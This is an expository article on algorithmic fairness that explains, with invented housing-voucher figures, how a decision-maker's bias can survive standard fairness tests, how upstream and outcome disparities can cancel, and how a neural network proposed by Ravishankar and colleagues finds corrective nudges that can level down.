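# Disparity inherited from biased human decisions: how a predictor of outcomes can look fair while the decision-maker's unfairness persists

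## How a human decision comes between a person and the outcome a model predicts

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models, built from past records, to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will return to hospital or a family will find a home. Research on algorithmic fairness asks whether the predictions serve different social groups, such as races or sexes, equally well, and researchers usually answer by comparing the predictions with what later happened. But what happened often depended on someone's decision, such as whether a loan officer approved a loan or a caseworker granted help. If those decisions favoured one group, the recorded outcomes include the effect, and a model can predict the outcomes equally well for both groups while the unequal decisions continue.

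Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, use the example of a housing agency that decides which applicants receive a voucher. Some applicants then obtain housing and others do not. Four letters describe the situation:

- **S** is group membership. S = 1 marks the protected group, meaning the group whose treatment is in question, and S = 0 marks everyone else.
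- **X** stands for the other attributes on file, such as income and household size.
- **H** is the human decision. H = 1 means that the agency granted a voucher.
- **Y** is the outcome. Here Y = 1 means that the applicant found housing, which is good for the applicant.

The agency considers S and X and decides H. Then S, X and H influence Y. For example, a landlord may respond to the voucher (H), the applicant's income (X) and the applicant's race (S). X may also be correlated with S. P(H | S, X) describes how the agency behaves, and P(Y | H, S, X) describes what happens afterwards. Either or both can be biased against the protected group.

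The agency also knows things that aren't in the file. For example, many US cities have rationed housing support with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe it as an hour-long conversation between caseworker and client about personal history and stigmatized risks. The caseworker forms impressions that X doesn't include, and those impressions can affect the decision.

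The upstream disparity is the difference between groups in how often the decision goes in their favour, and the outcome disparity is the difference in how often the outcome occurs. *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, a 2026 paper on learning decision rules, makes much the same distinction between fairness of the action and fairness of the result. Neither disparity is bias by itself, since one group may contain more large families or more people in poor health. An upstream disparity counts as bias where relevant differences between people do not explain it. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and add that data alone are not enough to determine what is justified.

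### Four tests of a model's fairness

Suppose the agency trains a model to predict which applicants will find housing, and offers a deposit loan to everyone predicted to find it. Ŷ = 1 denotes this favourable prediction. The figures below are invented.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found housing (Y = 1) | 600 | 400 |
| Found housing, and the model predicted it | 480 | 320 |
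| Did not find housing (Y = 0) | 400 | 600 |
| Did not find housing, but the model predicted it | 80 | 120 |

**Demographic parity** requires that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0).

The model fails, because it predicts housing for 44% of the protected group (440 people) and 56% of the others (560).

**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates. Among people who do find housing, the model must have predicted it equally often in both groups:

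P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0).

The model passes, since 320 of 400 and 480 of 600 are both 80%.

**Equalized odds** adds the same demand for people who do not find housing, so that false positive rates are equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The model passes again, since 120 of 600 and 80 of 400 are both 20%.

**Calibration** concerns a score R between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Among people with the same score, the outcome must occur at the rate the score states, in every group:

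P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r, for every score r and both groups.

Calibration requires that if 50 members of the protected group have a score of 0.7, about 35 of them find housing, and that the same holds for any 50 others with that score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) states this condition separately for each bin of scores. The model in the table has only two possible predictions, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a two-level score is calibrated if each prediction is right equally often in each group. The model doesn't meet this condition, because a prediction of housing comes true for 86% of the S = 0 applicants who receive one and for 73% of those in the protected group.

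The same model passes two tests and fails two, and people disagree about which test matters. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because they found demographic parity inadequate. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome rate differs between groups.

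More important here, all four tests are calculated from predictions (or scores), outcomes and group membership, without using H. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. As an example, two cities could have records that both produce the table above.

| | City A, S = 0 | City A, S = 1 | City B, S = 0 | City B, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a voucher | 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Found housing with a voucher | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
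| Found housing without one | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Found housing overall | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In City A the agency gives the protected group a third as many vouchers, which accounts for the whole gap in housing (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, against 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%). In City B the agency treats the groups alike and the gap arises afterwards, perhaps because landlords turn people away. If the model's predictions are distributed as in the first table, all four tests give identical results in the two cities. Someone who had only the predictions, outcomes and group membership could not tell which city the data came from. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no oblivious test can distinguish certain causal structures, even when people would judge their fairness differently.

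The cities need different remedies. City A should change how it hands out vouchers. City B already hands them out equally, so closing its gap through the agency alone would mean giving the protected group more vouchers. The two disparities can also have opposite effects and cancel out, leaving no gap in the outcome.

Satisfying equalized odds in City A is therefore no evidence that the agency behaves fairly. Traag and Waltman go further, arguing that predictions with equal error rates reproduce any disparity in the outcome. In their example, racial bias affects who gets a job, having a job affects income, and a model infers from income who has a job. The predictions satisfy equalized odds but still reproduce the racial disparity. Requiring demographic parity in the deposit loans would give both groups loans at the same rate, which may be worth doing, but City A would still give vouchers to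 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

### Three ways a decision enters the data

In the voucher example, the decision changes what happens to the applicant. Decisions can also affect a model's training data in other ways, and what the model learns depends heavily on how they affect it.

**The decision changes the outcome.** Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call this an intervention effect. A model trained on recorded outcomes estimates how people fared under the decisions made at the time. In City A, it therefore associates the protected group with a 40% chance of housing, although the figure would be 60% if the agency gave both groups vouchers at the same rate. If the model is used to find people who need help, it will rate people who did well only because they received help as not needing it.

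**The decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.** If the agency follows up only the applicants who received vouchers, the model learns only from people the agency chose, and the agency doesn't see the model's errors on everyone else. Researchers call such data selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In one, the missing outcome exists but is hidden, as when a refused applicant finds a flat and nobody records it. In the other, the outcome never occurs, as when a bank refuses a loan and there is nothing to repay.

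**The decision is the label.** Here the agency trains a model to predict who received a voucher, perhaps to automate the paperwork, and the model learns to reproduce the agency's decisions, including their bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. Its program, built on old admission files, discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Equalized odds doesn't protect against this, because the formula now uses H in place of Y. A perfect copy of City A's agency would satisfy it, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups.

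One decision can do more than one of these things. A judge who detains a defendant before trial prevents any missed court date, the outcome a risk model is meant to predict, and also removes the defendant from the useful data.

### The outcome under the decision not taken

City A's problem is easy to state once there is a way to write down what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians use potential outcomes for this. Every applicant has two: Y¹, the outcome with a voucher, and Y⁰, the outcome without one. An applicant with Y⁰ = 0 and Y¹ = 1 finds housing only if the agency helps. One with Y⁰ = 1 and Y¹ = 1 finds it either way, and a voucher makes no difference to whether that person is housed. The recorded outcome is whichever of the two the decision brought about:

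Y = H × Y¹ + (1 − H) × Y⁰.

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person at the same time, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Averages can sometimes be estimated, however. If City A had assigned its vouchers by lottery within each group, the share of unassisted applicants who found housing, 30% in each group, would be a good estimate of how often Y⁰ = 1 in that group. The groups would then have equal prospects without help, even though their recorded outcomes are 60% and 40%. Under the same assumption, the estimates for City B are 40% and 20%. Comparing potential outcomes therefore distinguishes the two cities, which the four tests could not do.

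Real agencies seldom run lotteries, so researchers rely on assumptions. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out three for estimating Y⁰:

- One person's decision must not affect another's outcome. In a tight housing market this is doubtful, since a family with a voucher may take the flat that a family without one would have rented.
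- The file must contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without help. Then, among applicants with identical files, the choice of who got a voucher was as good as random. No check on the records can confirm this, and the caseworker's hour of conversation is a reason to doubt it.
- Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of going without a voucher. If the agency helped every family with a newborn, its records contain nothing on how such families fare alone.

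Coston and colleagues also rewrite the fairness measures with Y⁰ in place of Y. The true positive rate becomes P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, S = s), and false positive rates and calibration change in the same way. Measures that use recorded outcomes are called observational, and those that fix one decision for everybody are called counterfactual. The term "counterfactual fairness" usually refers to whether a prediction or decision would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. The counterfactual measures here change the decision instead and leave the person's group as it is.

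### Why researchers simulate

To check whether a fairness test detects a biased agency, a researcher needs to know how biased the agency was. Real records do not show this, because they contain the caseworker's decision but not the one an unbiased caseworker would have made about the same person, and only one of the person's two potential outcomes. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise assumes that a true, unbiased labelling exists but is unknown, and that a possibly biased agent assigned the recorded labels.

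In a simulation, the researcher can generate the values that real records lack. A few lines of code could simulate City A. For each of 100,000 imaginary applicants, the program sets S by coin toss. It draws an unbiased decision that grants vouchers at a 60% rate in both groups, then produces the biased decision by withdrawing two thirds of the protected group's vouchers at random. It sets Y⁰ to 1 with probability 0.3 and Y¹ to 1 with probability 0.8, and copies only the outcome that matches the biased decision into the recorded file. The model trains on that file. The researcher keeps the full file and can compare the model's predictions with the unbiased decision and both potential outcomes for each person.

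In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) present software that adds a chosen bias to training data, applies a fairness correction, and compares the corrected predictions with the true labels from before the bias was added. They strongly recommend using it only on synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset, because one can rarely assume that real training data start out free of bias.

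The drawback of a simulation is that its result depends on the formulas. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design the simulated process to bring out the problem their method addresses, and that this can lead to overconfidence about messier settings. For example, my two-thirds rule for City A doesn't show what would happen in an agency whose bias varies from one caseworker to the next.

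Some researchers use semi-simulated data, which are real records with a generated decision or outcome added. Ravishankar and colleagues used datasets on credit, income and health that had no outcome downstream of the variable they treated as the human decision, so they generated one. People's attributes in such a dataset, and the correlations between them, are real, but the researchers still specify how the decision affects the outcome.

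## Housing vouchers: how two disparities can cancel in the outcome

City A and City B both had a gap in housing, 60% against 40%, so an auditor who looked only at outcomes would know that something needed explaining. But an agency can give one group half as many vouchers as the other without producing any gap in housing, if another difference between the groups offsets the disparity in vouchers. The voucher figures below are invented for illustration.

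### The formula

Three quantities describe each group s:

- **pₛ** = P(H = 1 | S = s) is the voucher rate.
- **qₛ** = P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S = s) is the chance of finding housing without a voucher.
- **aₛ** = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S = s) − qₛ is how much higher the chance is with one.

A share pₛ of the group has the higher chance and the rest have the lower one, so the group's housing rate is

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = (1 − pₛ)qₛ + pₛ(qₛ + aₛ) = qₛ + aₛpₛ.

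Subtracting the rate for S = 0 from the rate for S = 1 gives the outcome disparity:

a₁p₁ − a₀p₀ + b, where b = q₁ − q₀.

If a voucher adds the same amount, a, in both groups, this shortens to

ac + b, where c = p₁ − p₀.

Ravishankar and colleagues derive the formula in this form. The upstream disparity is c, and ac is the part of the outcome gap that arises through the voucher decision. The rest, b, is the gap among people without vouchers, which could come from landlords, savings, relatives or anything else. A negative value means a disadvantage for the protected group.

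*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) derives the same sum for university admissions, where men apply to science departments more often than women do and science departments admit more of their applicants. In one version, men are 20 percentage points more likely to apply to science, applying to science raises the chance of admission by 70 points, and the university ignores gender. The resulting admission gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 points. In the other version, the choice of department has no effect on admission, and the university raises men's chance of admission by 14 points. The gap is the same in both versions, but only the second university discriminates directly.

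### An agency whose voucher gap disappears

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Received a voucher | 60% | 30% |
| Found housing without one | 30% | 42% |
| Found housing with one | 70% | 82% |
| Found housing overall | 54% | 54% |

Here c = −0.3 and a = 0.4, so the voucher gap lowers the protected group's housing rate by 12 percentage points. But b = +0.12, perhaps because a local charity helps families in this group find flats whether or not they have a voucher, and the two effects sum to zero.

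If the agency raises the protected group's voucher rate to 60%, that group's housing rate rises to 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 66%, which opens a 12-point gap in its favour. Cutting the other group's voucher rate to 30% instead opens the same gap, with 54% of the protected group housed and 42% of the other group. Whenever the two groups have the same voucher rate, c is zero and only b remains.

The housing figures can't be used to tell whether the agency is biased, because they would be the same under two different explanations. The agency might give vouchers to people with the poorest prospects, in which case the charity's work is a relevant difference and could justify giving these families vouchers at a lower rate. Or it might know nothing about the charity and just turn these families away more often.

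An older example of this kind of cancellation comes from medicine. Hesslow published it in 1976, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells it. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who don't.

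### When the outcome gap is zero

Setting the general formula to zero gives b = a₀p₀ − a₁p₁. With unequal voucher rates, this can come about in several ways:

- **The voucher has no effect, and the groups don't otherwise differ.** Then a₁ = a₀ = 0 and b = 0. The agency may still be treating people unfairly, but the unfairness doesn't change who finds housing.
- **Another gap offsets the voucher gap.** The effect is the same in both groups and b = −ac, as in the table above.
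- **Unequal effects offset unequal rates.** Suppose the voucher rates are 0.6 and 0.3, the effects are 0.4 and 0.8, and b = 0. Vouchers add 24 points in each group. If 10% find housing unaided, both groups end at 34%. Raising the protected group's rate to 0.6 would bring it to 58%.

There is one more way, and it's easy to miss because aₛ compares the people who got vouchers with the people who didn't. That comparison equals the voucher's average effect only if the agency's choice of recipients has nothing to do with their prospects. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, avoid the problem by writing the gap in potential outcomes. Let τₛ be the average of Y¹ − Y⁰ in group s, meaning the true average effect of a voucher there. With the signs arranged to match the formula above, the outcome disparity is the sum of four parts:

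| Part | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | E[Y⁰ given S = 1] − E[Y⁰ given S = 0] | Different prospects if nobody had a voucher |
| Prevalence | τ₁(p₁ − p₀) | Different voucher rates |
| Effect | p₀(τ₁ − τ₀) | Vouchers that help one group more |
| Selection | Cov₁(H, Y¹ − Y⁰) − Cov₀(H, Y¹ − Y⁰) | Vouchers that reach the right people more reliably in one group |

The covariance in the last row is positive when people who would gain more from a voucher are more likely to get one. According to Yu and Elwert, no earlier decomposition included this part.

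The way an agency selects recipients can by itself hide a gap in voucher rates. Suppose that in both groups 30% of applicants would find housing anyway, 40% would find it only with a voucher, and 30% would fail either way. The agency gives vouchers to 60% of the S = 0 applicants at random, so 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 54% of them find housing. It gives vouchers to only 24% of the protected group, but all the recipients are people who would find housing only with a voucher, so 30% + 24% = 54% of the group find housing. The two groups have the same prospects and would gain the same amount from vouchers on average, but someone who read the recorded rates as causal would conclude otherwise. Among people without vouchers, 39% of the protected group found housing, compared with 30% of the others, and the apparent effect of a voucher is 61 percentage points in the protected group and 40 in the other.

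### Two worlds with the same outcome records

The first table shows the agency in World 1. In World 2, the agency gives vouchers to 60% of each group, and people in both groups have a 30% chance of housing without a voucher and a 70% chance with one.

| | World 1, S = 0 | World 1, S = 1 | World 2, S = 0 | World 2, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a voucher | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Found housing without one | 30% | 42% | 30% | 30% |
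| Found housing with one | 70% | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| Found housing overall | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

If each group makes up half the applicants, then in both worlds 27% of all applicants belong to S = 0 and found housing, 23% belong to S = 0 and didn't, and the protected group splits the same way. Those four numbers are the whole joint distribution of group and outcome, so every statistic that uses only S and Y has the same value in World 1 as in World 2. No test that uses only S and Y can tell the two worlds apart, and more records would only make the estimates of the four numbers more precise.

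A model trained only on group and outcome would give every applicant a score of 0.54 in either world. It would be calibrated in both groups and satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) concludes that when a statistical test of discrimination finds no dependence between group and decision, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "fair", because a process in which group affects the decision can also pass the test.

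### What else the auditor needs

An auditor who has a record of H for each applicant can tell the two worlds apart, because the groups' voucher rates are 60% and 30% in one and equal in the other. To measure how the difference in voucher rates affects housing, the auditor also needs the outcome broken down by voucher and group, which gives a₁, a₀ and b.

The breakdown is misleading without the rates. An auditor in World 1 who compared only people with the same voucher status would find the protected group ahead by 12 points both with and without vouchers, and might conclude that the other group needs help.

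In World 1, group and outcome are unrelated overall but related once H is known. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption* points out that this pattern fits equally well if the first and last variables both influence the middle one. For vouchers, that would mean people's later housing affected the agency's decision. The correlations don't rule this out, but the dates on the records do, because they show that the decision came first.

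The analysis also depends on which decision H stands for. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, describe how Los Angeles allocates housing to homeless people. A case manager uses the VI-SPDAT score to recommend someone for a type of housing, but whether the person receives it depends on what is available and whether a landlord agrees. Caseworkers have reported recommending many Black clients whom no landlord would take. If H means "recommended", those refusals appear in a₁ and make the decision look less effective for Black clients. If H means "received", they appear in c and make the agency seem responsible for a gap that landlords caused.

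Even with a complete record, causal conclusions require assumptions like those Coston and colleagues set out. Yu and Elwert need such assumptions about the voucher decision but not about group membership. This is an advantage over methods that estimate the "effect of race", since it's unclear what it would mean to intervene on someone's race.

### Equal vouchers or equal housing

Jo and colleagues prove a result about when a policy can give both groups the same voucher rate p and also produce equal housing rates. If vouchers are assigned without regard to who would benefit, c is zero in the formula, and equal housing rates require p(a₁ − a₀) = −b. The group with worse prospects would have to gain more from each voucher, by an amount that, multiplied by p, exactly offsets its disadvantage. Agencies control neither the difference in gains nor the difference in prospects, and Jo and colleagues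 conclude that the two kinds of equality hold together only in exceptional circumstances.

If an auditor has good reason to think that the groups have different prospects without help, and no reason to think that vouchers work differently for them, then equal housing rates are a reason to suspect that vouchers were given out unequally.

Los Angeles had the opposite combination. Jo and colleagues cite a 2018 report in which a committee of the city's homeless services authority found that the system seemed to match Black and White people to housing at equal rates, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), researchers presented policymakers with two alternatives: a system could guarantee equal allocation or equal rates of leaving homelessness.

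### Adding the applicant's other attributes

So far the examples have ignored X, the other attributes on file. Once X is included, each quantity can vary with the kind of applicant, and a group's housing rate is an average over the kinds it contains:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σₓ P(X = x | S = s) × [qₛ(x) + aₛ(x)pₛ(x)].

The groups can now differ in their makeup as well as their treatment. Suppose an agency gives vouchers to 80% of large families and 20% of small ones, regardless of group. Two thirds of the S = 0 applicants are large families, compared with one sixth of the protected group. The overall voucher rates are then 60% and 30%, the same as in World 1, although the agency treats families of the same size alike.

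Yu and Elwert have a second version of their decomposition for this situation. The analyst chooses which attributes may legitimately affect the decision, and the prevalence part then counts only differences between people who share those attributes:

Σₓ P(X = x | S = 1) × τ₁(x) × [p₁(x) − p₀(x)].

With family size as the chosen attribute, this is zero. If a voucher adds 40 points for everybody, the 12 points that the protected group loses through its lower voucher rate move to a separate term for the difference in family size. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether they belong there. Someone who thinks the agency favours large families *because* few of them belong to the protected group will not want family size as a chosen attribute. The same choice arises with mortgages, where an analyst might compare only applicants with equal credit scores.

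An auditor can also use X to expose some cancellations. Suppose large families in the protected group end up 10 points behind and small ones 10 points ahead, and each group has equal numbers of both. The overall gap is zero, but an auditor who splits the records by family size will find two gaps. But if the voucher gap and the other gap cancel *within* each family size, the auditor will find nothing by splitting the records this way. The auditor also can't split them by something that only the caseworker knew.

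Taking people's attributes into account doesn't remove the conflict between equal vouchers and equal housing. Jo and colleagues consider an agency that treats people with the same risk score alike, where the score perfectly captures each person's chance of finding housing without help. Outcomes will still usually be unequal. For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would find housing unaided, high-risk people are 50 percentage points more common in the second group, and a voucher raises a high-risk person's chance of being housed by 30 points. Giving a voucher to every high-risk person and nobody else closes only 0.5 × 30 = 15 points of the 20-point gap.

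### Exact cancellation and partial masking

In World 1, b had to be exactly 0.12 for the gap to vanish. The table changes only b. The voucher rates and the voucher's effect stay the same, so ac remains −0.12.

| b | Outcome disparity | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −0.24 | A gap twice as large as vouchers alone would cause |
| 0 | −0.12 | The full effect of the voucher gap |
| 0.06 | −0.06 | Half of it |
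| 0.12 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.18 | +0.06 | A gap in the protected group's favour |

Ravishankar and colleagues test a neural network on cases spaced along this range. The two disparities cancel exactly only when b is 0.12. Any other b between 0 and 0.24 shrinks or reverses the gap that vouchers cause.

Researchers who infer causes from statistical data usually assume that exact cancellation does not happen, an assumption called faithfulness. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) supports this assumption by proving that, for a given causal graph, the distributions that violate it are "nowhere dense", which means roughly that they don't cluster anywhere. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the parameters that come close to cancellation as a region around the exact cases. This region has volume even if the exact cases have none, and *Geometry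 of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) gives bounds on how much of the parameter space it takes up.

For an auditor, disparities that nearly cancel are about as bad as disparities that cancel exactly. *When Dependence Disappears* notes that a very weak dependence may be impossible to distinguish from none in a finite sample. With 1,000 applicants in each group and housing rates near 54%, an observed gap of less than about 4.4 percentage points isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If b were between 0.08 and 0.16, an audit of that size would more likely than not find no significant gap, even though one group gets half as many vouchers as the other.

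Hospital records contain a real case of partial masking. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) compared death rates between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients among about a million intensive-care patients in Australia, and between Black and White patients among about 39,000 at a Boston hospital. The outcome here is death, so a positive number is bad for the minority group.

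| Contribution to the minority group's death rate, in percentage points | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex (and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Chronic illness, reason for admission and severity | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Remaining direct difference | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Observed gap | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The observed gaps are small and point in opposite directions, but their components have the same signs in both countries. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than the others, which offset most of the harm from worse health and more emergency admissions. No single human decision corresponds to H here, and the split depends on the causal diagram the researchers assumed. They also doubt that the remaining difference reflects real protection. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely to enter intensive care for a medical reason, possibly because poor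 access to primary care let preventable conditions get worse. Such patients may be easier to save.

Exact cancellation is likely when somebody aims for it. The philosopher Weinberger reports an argument by Cartwright and Hoover that faithfulness will probably fail where a policymaker is trying to make two effects cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, argues the same for evolved systems that hold some quantity steady. A housing agency aiming for equal outcomes could check the housing rates each quarter and move vouchers towards whichever group was behind. If it held the voucher rate for S = 0 at 60%, it would settle on 30% for the protected group in World 1, and these unequal voucher rates would remove the gap in outcomes.

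## A network trained on both the decision and the outcome, tested on simulated data

An agency could try to equalize housing outcomes by shifting vouchers each quarter towards whichever group was behind. Ravishankar and colleagues do something similar with a small neural network. The network learns from past records how the agency decides and what happens to applicants afterwards, then finds a small change in the decisions that would close the gap in outcomes. The researchers want to give this change to caseworkers as a nudge, meaning advice that caseworkers are free to reject.

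### How the network works

The network passes its inputs, S and X, to a layer of hidden nodes. Each node multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network turns these outputs into a probability that H = 1, then uses H, S and X to calculate a probability that Y = 1.

Some of the hidden nodes reproduce the agency's observed decisions. A few added nodes, combined with these, produce the "desired" decisions. The desired decisions can therefore differ from the observed ones only through the added nodes, and the weights on those nodes show what differs. If the only large weight comes from S, the correction depends on group membership alone. Ravishankar and colleagues call the difference a representational disparity because they think of the hidden layer as the decision-maker's mental picture of the applicant.

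Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap | Difference between the groups in P(Y = 1) under the desired decisions | λ |
| Correction size | Sum of the absolute weights and constants on the added nodes | 1 − λ |
| Decision error | How badly the ordinary nodes predict the recorded decisions | 1,000 |
| Outcome error | How badly the network predicts the recorded outcomes | 1,000 |

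Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights of 1,000 make the network prioritize modeling the agency and the outcomes accurately over reducing the gap. The penalty on correction size pushes unnecessary weights to zero, which keeps the correction short enough to read.

The outcome gap in the first row is the whole gap, including any part that comes from differences in family size or income. An analyst who thinks some of those differences are legitimate cannot exclude them.

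### What the theorems prove

The added nodes shift an applicant's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, 30% has −0.85, and 1% has −4.6. The same shift changes the probability a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends. Adding 1.25 to the log-odds raises a probability of 30% to 60%, but raises 97% only to 99%.

Ravishankar and colleagues prove three theorems about the best correction. In all three, they assume that the network has already learned the agency's behaviour and the outcomes, that group membership is unrelated to the other attributes, and that the outcome doesn't depend on group membership once the decision is known.

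**Theorem 4.1** covers the simplest case, with no attributes except S, one added node, and λ close to 1, so that closing the gap matters far more than keeping the correction small. The node shifts the log-odds of group s by

w × max(0, vs + u),

where v is the weight from S to the node, u is the constant, and w is the weight from the node to the decision. Suppose the agency gives vouchers to 60% of the S = 0 applicants and 30% of the protected group, a log-odds gap of 1.25. With u = 0 the node does nothing for S = 0 and raises the protected group's log-odds by wv. Closing the gap requires wv = 1.25, and w + v is smallest when the two are equal, at about 1.12 each. The theorem shows that this is the best solution and that training reaches it from suitable starting weights.

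The solution gives the protected group more vouchers and takes none from anyone else, but only because of how the researchers coded the groups. Lowering the other group's rate instead would also require a non-zero u, and would increase the correction size from 2.24 to 3.16. If the codes were swapped, so that S = 1 marked the group with the 60% rate, the smallest correction would cut that group's rate to 30%.

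Theorem 4.2 allows other attributes and several added nodes, if the log-odds gap is the same for every kind of applicant. The best solution still uses a single added node, which depends only on S. Splitting the correction between two nodes is worse, because √x + √y is greater than √(x + y) for positive x and y. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution.

**Theorem 4.3** again assumes one node and no other attributes, but gives more weight to the size of the correction. The best solution may then leave part of the gap. In that solution, the network either moves the S = 1 group towards the other group or shifts both groups' log-odds by the same amount until both probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

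The theorems assume that the outcome depends on group only through the decision, so b is zero in the formula ac + b. If the voucher also has the same effect on everyone, closing the outcome gap and equalizing the decisions are the same task. The theorems therefore don't cover an agency like the one in World 1, where the two tasks conflict.

### Two tests on fully simulated data

To test Theorem 4.2, the researchers generated 100,000 records, 70,000 for training and 30,000 for testing. The decision rates were 0.3 in one group and 0.6 in the other. They set λ to 0.999, gave the network two added nodes and trained it 100 times. Each time, the outcome gap fell to the order of 0.001. Only one added node kept weights noticeably different from zero, and the product of its two weights had a magnitude of about 1.25, as the theorem predicts. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, but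 it did so every time in this simple setting.

The other test, of Theorem 4.3, used 100,000 records with a much larger log-odds gap of 5, from decision rates of 1% for S = 0 and 60% for S = 1. The outcome was equal to the decision (Y = H). With λ at 0.9, the result depended on the starting weights, which the researchers chose to show three different results. The decision rates in the table were calculated from the shifts and are approximate.

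| Ending | Shift in log-odds | Decision rates, S = 0 and S = 1 | Outcome gap | Correction size | Weighted sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the S = 1 group only | −3.19 | 1% and 6% | 0.047 | 3.57 | 0.400 |
| Raise both groups | +8.15 | 97% and 99.98% | 0.031 | 5.71 | 0.598 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 1% and 60% | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.541 |

Lowering the S = 1 group gives the smallest total, so it is the best solution by the measure the network is trained to minimise. It closes most of the gap by taking the favourable decision away from nine in ten of the people who used to get it, and the S = 0 group gains nothing.

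Raising both groups' rates leaves an even smaller outcome gap, about 0.03, and an equally small gap in decision rates, since Y = H. But the log-odds gap is still about 5, because the network added the same amount to both groups' log-odds. The weight from S is zero, so the added node doesn't use group membership. The gap in rates shrinks only because neither rate can go above 100%.

The old disparity is easy to see among the people who are still refused. They make up about 2.8% of the S = 0 group and 0.02% of the S = 1 group, so a member of the S = 0 group is more than 140 times as likely to be refused. An auditor who checked only the difference in rates would find 3 percentage points and might conclude that the agency had changed how it treats the groups. But if the agency later ran short of money and lowered everyone's log-odds of approval by the same amount, the approval rates could return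 to 1% for S = 0 and 60% for S = 1.

In that test, raising both groups was a worse solution that the network could get stuck in. Ravishankar and colleagues also give values that make it the best solution: λ = 0.9, starting log-odds of −2 for S = 0, and a gap of 10. The decision rates are then 12% and 99.97%. Raising everybody's log-odds by about 4.9 takes the 12% to 95% and gives a total of 0.49, compared with 0.597 for lowering the S = 1 group. The S = 0 group needs a fairly small increase to get near 100%, whereas the S = 1 group would have to come down almost the full 10.

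Raising only the S = 0 group would address the disparity directly, but it requires one more non-zero weight in the network and so incurs a larger penalty than raising everyone. The penalty is a sum of weights, so it doesn't depend on how many people's decisions change or how many vouchers the agency has.

The result is worse in the mirror-image case, where an agency gives vouchers to 88% of the S = 0 applicants and to almost nobody in the protected group (log-odds of 2 and −8). The best solution at λ = 0.9 lowers both groups' rates, so about 5% of the S = 0 applicants get vouchers and the protected group still gets practically none.

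Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that people become more equal because some lose and nobody gains. Equalizing decisions can also have this effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a medical treatment whose side effects make it worth having only for patients with at least a 50% chance of a good result. Fewer minority patients have that chance. A hospital that insisted on equal treatment rates might treat minority patients who would be better off without the treatment and withhold it from majority patients who would benefit.

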